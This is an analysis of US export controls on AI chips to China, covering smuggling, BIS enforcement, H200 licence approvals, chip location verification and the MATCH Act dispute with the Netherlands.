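The gap between Chinese models and their competitors may now widen. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. Ahmed also mentions American action against copying, so the chip controls would not cause all of that delay.

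A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a developer can serve. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and weaker demand for business software in China must account for some of the difference. But Chinese developers can get round the limit by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that data centres outside China are helping Chinese models to spread. The customer or a foreign cloud company supplies the chips, so the developer can gain users worldwide without owning more hardware. But it earns less from these users and still needs its own chips to train its next model.

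### Denial, delay and the ceiling

The controls had failed to fully deny China frontier hardware by the end of 2025. It had access to hundreds of thousands of the best American chips, even if that was fewer than it wanted. On the medians above, smuggled and rented chips made up slightly more than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies, though much of this access was lawful. Grunewald put the share at almost half in November 2026.

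The controls have done better at causing delay, though leaks have shortened it considerably. Based on Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, Chinese companies had about 3.05 million H100e, 2.2 times the 1.36 million they would have had without smuggled or rented chips. If better methods cut costs fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, that difference equals about seven months of progress. Rented chips alone account for three or four of those months. This very rough conversion suggests that a lead of several months might have been about twice as long without the leaks.

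How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, as central to the debate over American controls. If that process has begun, a developer with a seven-month lead could use it to move further ahead. The lead will matter much less if progress slows, because China can then use older chips to catch up.

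Whether a ceiling on quantity has held depends on how Washington defines it. If rented chips count, a ceiling set at millions of chips had clearly failed by the end of 2025, when Chinese companies had the equivalent of about three million H100s. A ceiling of a fifth of the world's computing power held on the median estimates, which put Chinese companies' share at 14% or 15% even with rented chips, although the top of ChinaTalk's range is 23%.

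A ceiling defined as a share is more useful because the size of a frontier training run keeps growing. Two million H100e was about 10% of the world total at the end of 2025 but would be about 4% a year later, if sales grew as expected. A share is also easier to enforce, since smugglers would have to multiply their shipments by about two and a half each year just to keep China's smuggled chips at a constant share of the world total. American licences could raise China's share much faster. If Washington allowed Nvidia to deliver a million H200s to China, those chips would add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the smuggling up to the end of 2025.

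## Does the United States enforce its own policy?

An export licence can allow more chips into China in a day than most smugglers move in a year, so the United States has to control its own approvals as well as catch offenders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for both.

### A small agency and a large trade

Congress gave BIS $235 million for the financial year ending September 2026, up from $191 million the year before. That pays for roughly 600 people, who handle nearly 40,000 licence applications a year and police exports ranging from aircraft parts to laboratory chemicals. Even at Epoch AI's lower markup, the people along the alleged Supermicro route would have earned about $255 million, more than BIS's budget for the year.

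BIS posts about a dozen export control officers abroad. Much of their work is end-use checks, which are visits to buyers to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist pointed out that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

In recent years BIS has completed about 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering all kinds of goods. By McGuire's count, Nvidia alone sold about 4.5 million accelerators in 2025, enough for about 560,000 eight-chip servers. If half of those servers went abroad and BIS checked nothing else, it could make one visit for about every 190 servers.

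That ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because one visit can cover a data centre with thousands of machines. The quality of inspections matters at least as much as their number. The Commerce Department arranged an inspection in the Supermicro case, and the defendants allegedly prepared for it with dummy servers. More such visits would achieve little unless the officers also switched machines on and came back without warning. They can't always do this, because they need the host government's consent to work abroad. In China, the commerce ministry has to agree to each check.

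The November 2026 rule gives the same staff more to do, including licences for five more countries and case-by-case reviews of data centres with Chinese customers. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not publish its evidence on each country, or show how much diversion the new licences would stop beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would.

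### Fines and profits

BIS can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. It has used this power against large companies.

- **Seagate** agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of hard drives. BIS put the fine at more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales.
- **Cadence**, the design software company, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million over sales worth some $45 million to a Chinese military university.
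- **Applied Materials** agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking tools to SMIC through South Korea. That was twice the value of the tools, the most the law allows.

Each company lost more than it had gained, and a listed company with a reputation to protect has good reason to avoid the same treatment. None of these cases involved AI accelerators, though, and the economics of smuggling them are different. Suppose a trader buys a consignment of servers for $10 million and sells it in China for $15 million. If BIS treats the purchase as a single violation, the maximum fine is $20 million. If the trader has a one-in-four chance of paying that fine, the expected fine is $5 million, which equals the profit. If the consignment sells for $20 million, the trader breaks even when the chance is one in two.

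Epoch AI's central guess for the share of diversion that is discovered is also one in four. Even then, a fine may go unpaid, because a front company can close with nothing in its bank account and defendants can flee. Two of the four defendants in the Supermicro case are fugitives. Fines therefore deter mainly manufacturers. The serious deterrent for brokers is prison, provided they live in or travel to a country where the authorities will arrest them.

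### From the H20 to the H200

Prosecutors pursue people who ship chips without a licence, but BIS can make the same shipment lawful by granting one. BIS doesn't need a vote in Congress to do this, and licence applications are normally confidential by law, so outsiders may not learn who is buying. A single licence for 75,000 chips allows the export of as many chips as about 188 smuggled consignments of 400.

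The Trump administration first reversed itself over the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. After months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in July to allow the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended them by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The agreement to share the revenue followed in August.

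By then Beijing had become the obstacle to sales. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October.

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). The H200 has about 6.7 times the processing power of the H20, and *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (Engadget) describes it as Nvidia's second-best processor. Five months earlier, Washington had allowed sales of the fourth-best.

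BIS set the terms in January. Besides the cap at half of US sales volume, Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) lists technical tests by a third party, proof that American customers have enough supply, and a promise from the buyer not to use the chips for military purposes. The tests take place in the United States, which also helps the government collect its 25%. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips come from Taiwan, so the government can charge an import tariff when they arrive for testing.

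A laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 and not something faster, but it can't determine what the buyer will do with it. Invezz reports that analysts doubted anyone could enforce the conditions once the chips were in China.

### What BIS approved and what China received

Licence records rarely become public, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released some under the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters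 report, dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026.

The table lists the buyers named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), counting subsidiaries with their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
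| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These total 572,000, so other buyers account for the remaining 308,000 or so. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), and AMD's comparable MI325X as about 1.3. If all the approvals were for chips of that class, BIS authorised at least 880,000 H100e in six months, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled in total up to the end of 2025.

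Four of the buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That is in tension with a ban on military use, although the list does not prohibit exports. Inquisitr also notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved them. The committee also accused Nvidia of asking to sell through "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

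BIS marked the records "Approved, not shipped", and very little seems to have shipped at first. In May, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributed the delay to both Beijing's security concerns and the American conditions. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

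Beijing has treated the H200 as a stopgap. Engadget reports that China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* describes a plan to let only some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number, to relieve a shortage. Chinese officials have reason to ration imports, since too many H200s would take customers from Huawei, but developers who cannot get enough Huawei chips need some.

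*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony unless nearly all of them arrived after July, and it fits poorly with Nvidia's statement, reported by EconoTimes, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. If the figure is right, Chinese customs officers are now the main barrier keeping Chinese developers from a stock of chips almost as large as everything smuggled up to 2025.

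### The company with the empty office

Before a chip is sold, BIS is supposed to vet the companies involved. One company that passed, New Matrix, had permission to build H200s into servers. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) visited its registered address for a New York Times investigation, published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. The address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, was a bare grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling in place of lights. New Matrix was only 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it.

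Mills reports that Chinese corporate records connect the owners of New Matrix to Wise Road Capital. The Commerce Department blacklisted that private equity fund in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive chip companies. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, stresses that this is conjecture and that no government has confirmed it. A new company can have an empty registered office for innocent reasons, but reporters could find the vacancy by visiting and the ownership link by searching public records.

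The Times had raised similar questions in September about another approved company, Maginfra. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that both Maginfra and New Matrix have ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military.

Haste may be part of the explanation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three anonymous sources who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, the agency meant to correct for the seller's impatience had become impatient itself, and its staff faced the same kind of pressure that a Supermicro board member allegedly put on that company's compliance team.

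### Reasons for selling

The administration argues that Chinese developers will build on somebody's chips, so it is better for them to depend on American ones. Every Nvidia sale in China is revenue that Huawei does not get. The United States keeps its best chips for itself and its partners, and takes a quarter of the price of those sold to China. Kessler defended the January rule by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". As chips improve, a limit set in 2022 does come to cover hardware that is further behind the most advanced.

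Huang made much the same case to the Senate on 3 December 2026. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), he said that China should have access to earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure. Nvidia would profit from that policy, though he might also be right.

Critics answer that dependence requires Beijing's cooperation. China has rationed the H20 and H200 to protect its own chipmakers, so it can take the computing power it needs now and still reserve a market for Huawei. The past year's record supports the critics on this point. They also object that the H200 isn't old enough to be harmless. Most of the smuggled chips that Epoch AI counted for 2024 were H100s or H200s, so the licences let Chinese companies buy legally what smugglers used to bring them.

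It is not clear that the approved chips have arrived, which weakens the critics' case. So far the policy has brought Washington little revenue and Chinese developers little computing power. Beijing has done more than BIS to limit that computing power.

Sudden changes also make the rules harder to enforce, because companies and foreign governments cannot tell which rules will last. On 20 November, a day after BIS's new licensing system for foreign data centres took effect, Trump told reporters that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised "tremendous penalties". He also said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

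### Congress and the Megaspeed inquiry

The top Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees want to know whether politics slowed the investigation of Megaspeed. They asked Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. They gave him until 1 December to answer.

The Commerce and Justice departments have published their own timeline of the case. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. BIS agents visited a site in Singapore that June, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Prosecutors commonly take over a case that turns criminal, so the transfer is not proof of impropriety. The charges of 8 December, which allege that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed, also make it difficult to argue that the department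 suppressed the case.

BIS's delay in restricting Megaspeed is harder to explain. It added the company to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the visit to Singapore, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Investigators sometimes postpone a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed must have known something was wrong when Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

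The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, was helping Chinese companies get around US export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

Huang testified at the Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Lawmakers intend to keep investigating.

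### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Several members of Congress want the chips to provide evidence of their own location. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends a random number to an accelerator. The accelerator signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the computer measures how long this takes. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five of them travelling each way, so the accelerator is at most 1,000 km from the computer. The general formula is

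maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. An accelerator that answers a signal from Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A smuggler could try to cheat by using a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 km a millisecond, but that would raise the maximum possible distance only to 1,500 km.

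Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the accelerator is usually much closer than the maximum distance implied by the reply time. These delays can make it seem further away but never nearer. Routing the signal through another country to hide the accelerator's location, as people do with a virtual private network, only delays the reply more.

A slow reply proves very little about where an accelerator is. One in Malaysia on a congested network might take 40 milliseconds to answer, which is also long enough for a reply from Shanghai. The method also works less well near China's border. A trusted computer in Hanoi, about 140 km from China, would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. A checking system therefore needs trusted computers close to the data centres it covers.

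Such checks would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme harder to carry out. A dummy server with a convincing label still has no working accelerator, and so no key to sign with. Nvidia would not have had to catalogue Megaspeed's equipment by hand to discover that tens of thousands of chips were missing, because those chips would not have responded to the checks.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in Shenzhen, or it may be broken, switched off or still in its box. The operator of a Chinese data centre can keep smuggled chips off the internet, and somebody who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer the check from anywhere. Location checks also don't help with remote access, because an accelerator in Johor passes whether its user is a Malaysian bank or ByteDance.

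Nvidia has developed software that can report a chip's location, and until recently customers could choose whether to install it. Mills cites a Bloomberg report from November 2026 that Nvidia now requires companies, particularly in Southeast Asia, to enrol in its monitoring system if they want to become official cloud partners. Enrolled companies do not automatically share location data with Nvidia or the US government. A company that intends to divert its chips can therefore forgo partner status, or enrol and withhold the data.

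Nvidia has long opposed building remote controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could use them. Beijing's complaint about the H20 was partly about tracking, so a visible American location system could also cost Nvidia lawful sales in China. Supporters of a denial policy would not mind losing those sales, but buyers in other countries might also worry about tracking. A system that only measures how long a chip takes to reply is easier to defend to them than one that can switch chips off.

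### The two bills in the defence act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress intervene in licensing. Both are now in the annual defence bill, together with the MATCH Act on allied toolmakers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

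The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, then to final votes in both chambers. As of 9 December it was not law, though Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the chip provisions within days. Techkoll reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has agreed to include all three measures. It also reports fears that leaders will tie the defence bill to a temporary budget, which could make a government shutdown more likely.

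As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give exporters six months to equip restricted chips with location verification before shipping them abroad. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved from its approved location, reached a different user or been tampered with. This duty matters as much as the technology, because an enrolled data centre does not currently have to report what it knows. The requirement would cover only new exports, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China. BIS would also need staff to follow up the reports, and a system covering millions of chips will produce many false alarms.

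Mast's AI Overwatch Act would have Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced AI chips for China and a few other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, after adding a ban on selling Blackwell chips to those countries. The bill would also make it easier for trusted American companies to get licences for data centres in friendly countries.

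Under such a procedure, Congress would have learned about the 75,000-chip licences before BIS issued them, not months later, and its staff might have looked up New Matrix's address. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, opposes using the defence bill for this purpose. He argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that the chip measures would harm the American industry they are supposed to protect.

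Congress's power to block sales may be limited in practice, because a president who wants to sell can veto the resolution, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never overridden a veto on an arms sale. The president would therefore still largely decide whether to sell chips below the Blackwell class, including the H200, but would have to do so in public.

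## Can Washington compel its allies to match its controls?

The MATCH Act, the third chip measure in the defence bill, would give the Dutch, Japanese and other supplier governments a deadline to adopt American-style controls on chipmaking tools. If they missed it, Washington would have to control their companies' tools itself. BIS already claims jurisdiction over nearly every advanced tool and could do this now by dropping its exemptions for allied countries.

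### The timetable

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version on 13 April. Both bills set the same sequence of deadlines. The dates below assume that the president signs on 20 December 2026 and that the final law keeps the periods set in the bills.

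| Days after signature | What officials must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start talks with supplier countries | 20 December 2026 |
| 60 | List the tools and factories to be covered | 18 February 2027 |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks | 20 March 2027 |
| 150 | Complete the American controls and report which allies have matched them | 19 May 2027 |
| 240 | Meet the same deadline, if they have used the waiver | 17 August 2027 |

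The Commerce and State departments would draw up the list of tools together and revise it every year. The list would also determine which governments Washington has to persuade, because the bills define an allied supplier country as any friendly country that makes a listed tool. Listing lithography machines would bring in the Netherlands and Japan, and adding the machines that join stacked memory chips could bring in South Korea and Austria.

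American diplomats would ask each of these governments to require a licence for sending the listed tools anywhere in China, with a policy of denial. They would also ask for a similar requirement for anything sent to a listed factory, and for servicing equipment there. The U.S. Senate bill exempts existing factories in China from the countrywide requirement if their owners are based outside the adversary countries. That would exempt the large memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run there.

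An ally could also satisfy the Senate bill with a policy that has "the same practical effect". This wording could matter a great deal to the Dutch, who argue that EU law forbids a blanket policy of refusing exports to China. If they judged each application separately and refused them all, as they have with EUV machines, they would probably meet the bill's requirement.

The two bills differ in what they require at 150 days. Under the Senate bill, officials certify for each country either that it has matched American controls, or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine national security. Only the second certification triggers American controls on that country's tools. Officials who thought the talks were going slowly but well could not honestly make either certification. Under the House bill, unless officials can certify that every supplier country has matched,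 they must list those that have not and impose the controls, without any national security test.

They could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defence and energy agreed. To do so, they would have to certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls, and report what they had done to stop China stockpiling tools in the meantime. Allies might well need the extra time. In 2023 the Dutch took almost six months from announcing their controls on DUV machines to enforcing them, which is longer than the original 150 days but within the 240 allowed with a postponement.

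If the talks failed, the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over the ally's listed tools, restrict the use of essential American components in them, or both. It would also require a licence to service equipment in the listed Chinese factories and would normally refuse it. Restricting components could stop ASML's Californian subsidiary, Cymer, from supplying light sources for scanners going to China.

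An ally that later adopted equivalent controls could ask officials to lift the American ones. The bills permit officials to do so but do not require it. If officials lift the controls and the ally then weakens its own, they must reimpose the American controls within 60 days of finding out.

### From the first drafts to the defence bill

The Senate bill names five Chinese companies: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei. The House bill as introduced adds ten companies that make or supply chipmaking equipment, including Naura, AMEC and SMEE. One of the ten, ACM Research, is headquartered in California but does most of its business in China. Each bill lists its companies in an introductory statement of Congress's opinion, which does not itself restrict anyone.

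The longer list had a wider aim. Cutting off SMIC limits the chips China can make now, and cutting off Naura's supply of foreign components also limits the chipmaking tools China can make later.

Baumgartner scaled the House bill back within two weeks, after companies in the United States and abroad objected. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the new draft dropped many restrictions, including the countrywide ban on cryogenic etchers. It kept the restriction that matters most to ASML, the ban on immersion DUV machines. Servicing would still need a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse one as a matter of policy.

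Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out that the concession on etchers was smaller than it looked, because BIS already restricts etchers bound for advanced factories. It also reports that all five companies stayed in the bill, whereas Freifeld mentions only CXMT, YMTC and SMIC as barred customers. The change on servicing is probably the larger concession. A policy of denial would force ASML's engineers to leave SMIC's advanced plants, while case-by-case review would let them stay for as long as BIS kept approving the work.

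The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. By July, senators were set to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. This would be faster than passing it through separate votes.

In December, the act's place in the defence bill was still uncertain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the act too broad and thought it might have to wait. Negotiators included the act in the bill they published later that day.

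Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the negotiated version is softer than the original. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that companies are now allowed to sell to China. This suggests that the component route has survived. McGuire also said the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

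As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on the negotiated bill. The House could do so that week.

### Why the sponsors want a deadline

Baumgartner says the aim is to keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" out of China. Congress is also acting because the administration, as Freifeld notes, has held back updates to the tool controls and relaxed those on chips. ChinaTalk considers it important that no future president could undo the act's controls alone, although the House bill as introduced would have expired after five years.

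The sponsors also argue that matching controls would be fairer to American toolmakers. If Lam Research may not sell etching machines to a listed Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron may, the factory still gets its machines and Lam loses the sale. Tokyo Electron can spend some of the profit on research and compete with Lam in other markets. A control that only one supplier observes can therefore leave China no worse off and the supplier's country slightly weaker. American toolmakers have complained about this since 2022.

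But the toolmakers' complaint supports any rule that treats the companies equally, including a looser one. The first House bill alarmed them as well as their foreign rivals, because it also added new restrictions on American sales. If nobody could sell to China, the only benefit to Applied Materials and Lam would be that they stopped losing ground to competitors.

The sponsors set the deadline because four years of diplomacy had moved slowly. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules in 2023, and the Dutch tightened theirs twice more, but neither country agreed to a general ban on servicing. A government that expects talks to continue indefinitely has little reason to give up a profitable trade this year. The Senate bill nevertheless describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path" and mentions positive incentives before compulsion.

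### What the allies object to

The Dutch government's main objection is to Washington deciding what ASML can sell. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico in November that the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes a formal rejection that cited sovereignty and the risk to ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, had already come away irritated from talks in Washington in June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

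According to ABC News, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because rules and agreements already exist. But the current Dutch rules are not enough if Washington wants to stop China from making AI chips at all, because ASML can still repair the machines that SMIC uses to make them.

Maroš Šefčovič, the European Commission's trade commissioner, objected in early December to allies imposing export restrictions on each other and said they should agree on them through consultation. This does not rule out stricter controls. A European government could agree with Washington about SMIC and still not want American officials to decide which Dutch machines may be exported, because those officials could later use the same power for a purpose the government opposed.

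Japan has generally raised such concerns more quietly than the Netherlands, but Japanese companies may have even more at stake. Tokyo Electron had sales of about ¥2.4 trillion in the year to March 2025, roughly two-fifths of it from China. If it had to leave a Chinese factory, Naura and AMEC could permanently take over some of the business. The April changes helped Tokyo Electron by removing the countrywide ban on cryogenic etchers, which both it and Lam make.

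ASML reported roughly €9.5 billion of revenue from China in 2025, which is the most the act could cost it in a year at that level of trade. It could still sell its less precise DUV machines to factories that are not on the list. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion of sales was at risk. In October, IO+ gave a figure of up to $9 billion (more than €8 billion).

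ASML would probably lose less than that in total. China's share of its revenue has since fallen to about a fifth, and Morningstar thinks other customers would take most of the machines China could not buy. Chipmakers in Taiwan or Texas can use scanners built for Chinese customers. But ASML can't replace the income from servicing machines in China, and some Chinese customers might not return even if the rules changed.

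Washington has given its allies another grievance. It is hard to persuade a Dutch minister that ASML must give up billions of euros to keep computing power from China while Washington lets Nvidia sell it there. The defence bill's ban on Blackwell exports would not fully resolve this, because Nvidia could still sell the H200.

### Three ways the threat could fail

The EU has two laws it might use against the MATCH Act. The Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws that apply beyond their own countries' borders. If the Commission added the MATCH Act to the list, ASML would break European law by complying with the act and American law by refusing. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond with tariffs or limits on investment and public contracts when a foreign country uses trade to force a policy on a member state.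 The MATCH Act seems to fit that definition because it threatens Dutch exports until the Dutch government adopts particular controls.

The Blocking Statute probably would not protect ASML. In 2018 President Trump restored sanctions on Iran, and the EU added them to the statute's list. The French oil company Total left its Iranian gas project anyway, because it could not risk losing American banks and investors. ASML depends on the United States even more directly, for components and for customers such as Intel and Micron. The Anti-Coercion Instrument is a more serious threat because it would penalize the United States without requiring ASML to defy anyone. But it is slow, because the Commission has up to four months to investigate, member states then vote, and further talks come before any penalty.

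ASML could try to redesign its machines without American parts, which would mean replacing Cymer's light sources and the modules ASML builds in Connecticut. The European satellite maker Thales Alenia Space tried something similar after the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999. It sold satellites that it said contained no parts covered by those rules, so that customers could launch them cheaply on Chinese rockets. It gave up the product line after the State Department found that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified some of the electronics.

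ASML would find it harder to design out American parts, because a scanner has far more parts than a satellite. The direct product rule would also cover a scanner with no American parts. Redesign could still weaken the threat in practice, because Washington would have fewer deliveries to stop if ASML ignored it. A redesign would take years, so it matters little for the 2027 deadline but much more for whether Washington could use the same threat again in the 2030s.

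Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament on 9 December that the Match Act might pass and still not be carried out, because the administration would first have to decide how to implement it (Nieuws.nl, *ASML en de Match Act*, 2026). ASML has an interest in calming its investors, but there is a recent precedent. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and allowed the president one 90-day extension. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement for about a year, until a sale went through.

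The officials who would have to punish the Netherlands also have discretion over what goes on the list, what counts as the "same practical effect" and whether an ally is making progress. The House bill as introduced would make it hard for a court to overrule them, because it adopts a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that excludes the usual judicial review of agency decisions. ASML could not easily challenge a control, and a competitor could not easily sue to have one imposed. Congress could hold hearings or withhold money, but it can't write export regulations from day to day.

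The administration also has a reason to hesitate. It suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies to preserve a truce with Beijing, and a ban on servicing Chinese chip factories would provoke Beijing much more.

The threat could still change behaviour before Washington carried it out. When BIS applied the direct product rule to Huawei's chip designs in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, which had been its second-largest customer. Taiwan's government did not tell TSMC to resist. If ASML believed Washington would follow through, it might cut back its work at SMIC whatever the Dutch government said.

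### The Soviet pipeline

President Reagan tried something very similar in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply its turbines and compressors. Many of the turbines used rotors made by General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped General Electric from sending more rotors for the project.

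European factories could partly get round the ban because the French company Alsthom was licensed to make the same rotors. So on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence.

The allies told their companies to deliver anyway. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from obeying the American order. France requisitioned compressors from Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, and the equipment left for the Soviet Union in August. Washington responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology, and did the same to other European suppliers in the following weeks. It soon narrowed those penalties to oil and gas equipment.

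In September a court in The Hague considered the case of Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company. Sensor had refused to deliver seismic instruments that a French customer was buying for the Soviet Union. The judge found that international law gave the United States no right to control the sale, and ordered Sensor to deliver.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He announced at the same time that the allies had agreed to work towards a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied joining any such agreement. The pipeline was carrying gas to France by early 1984.

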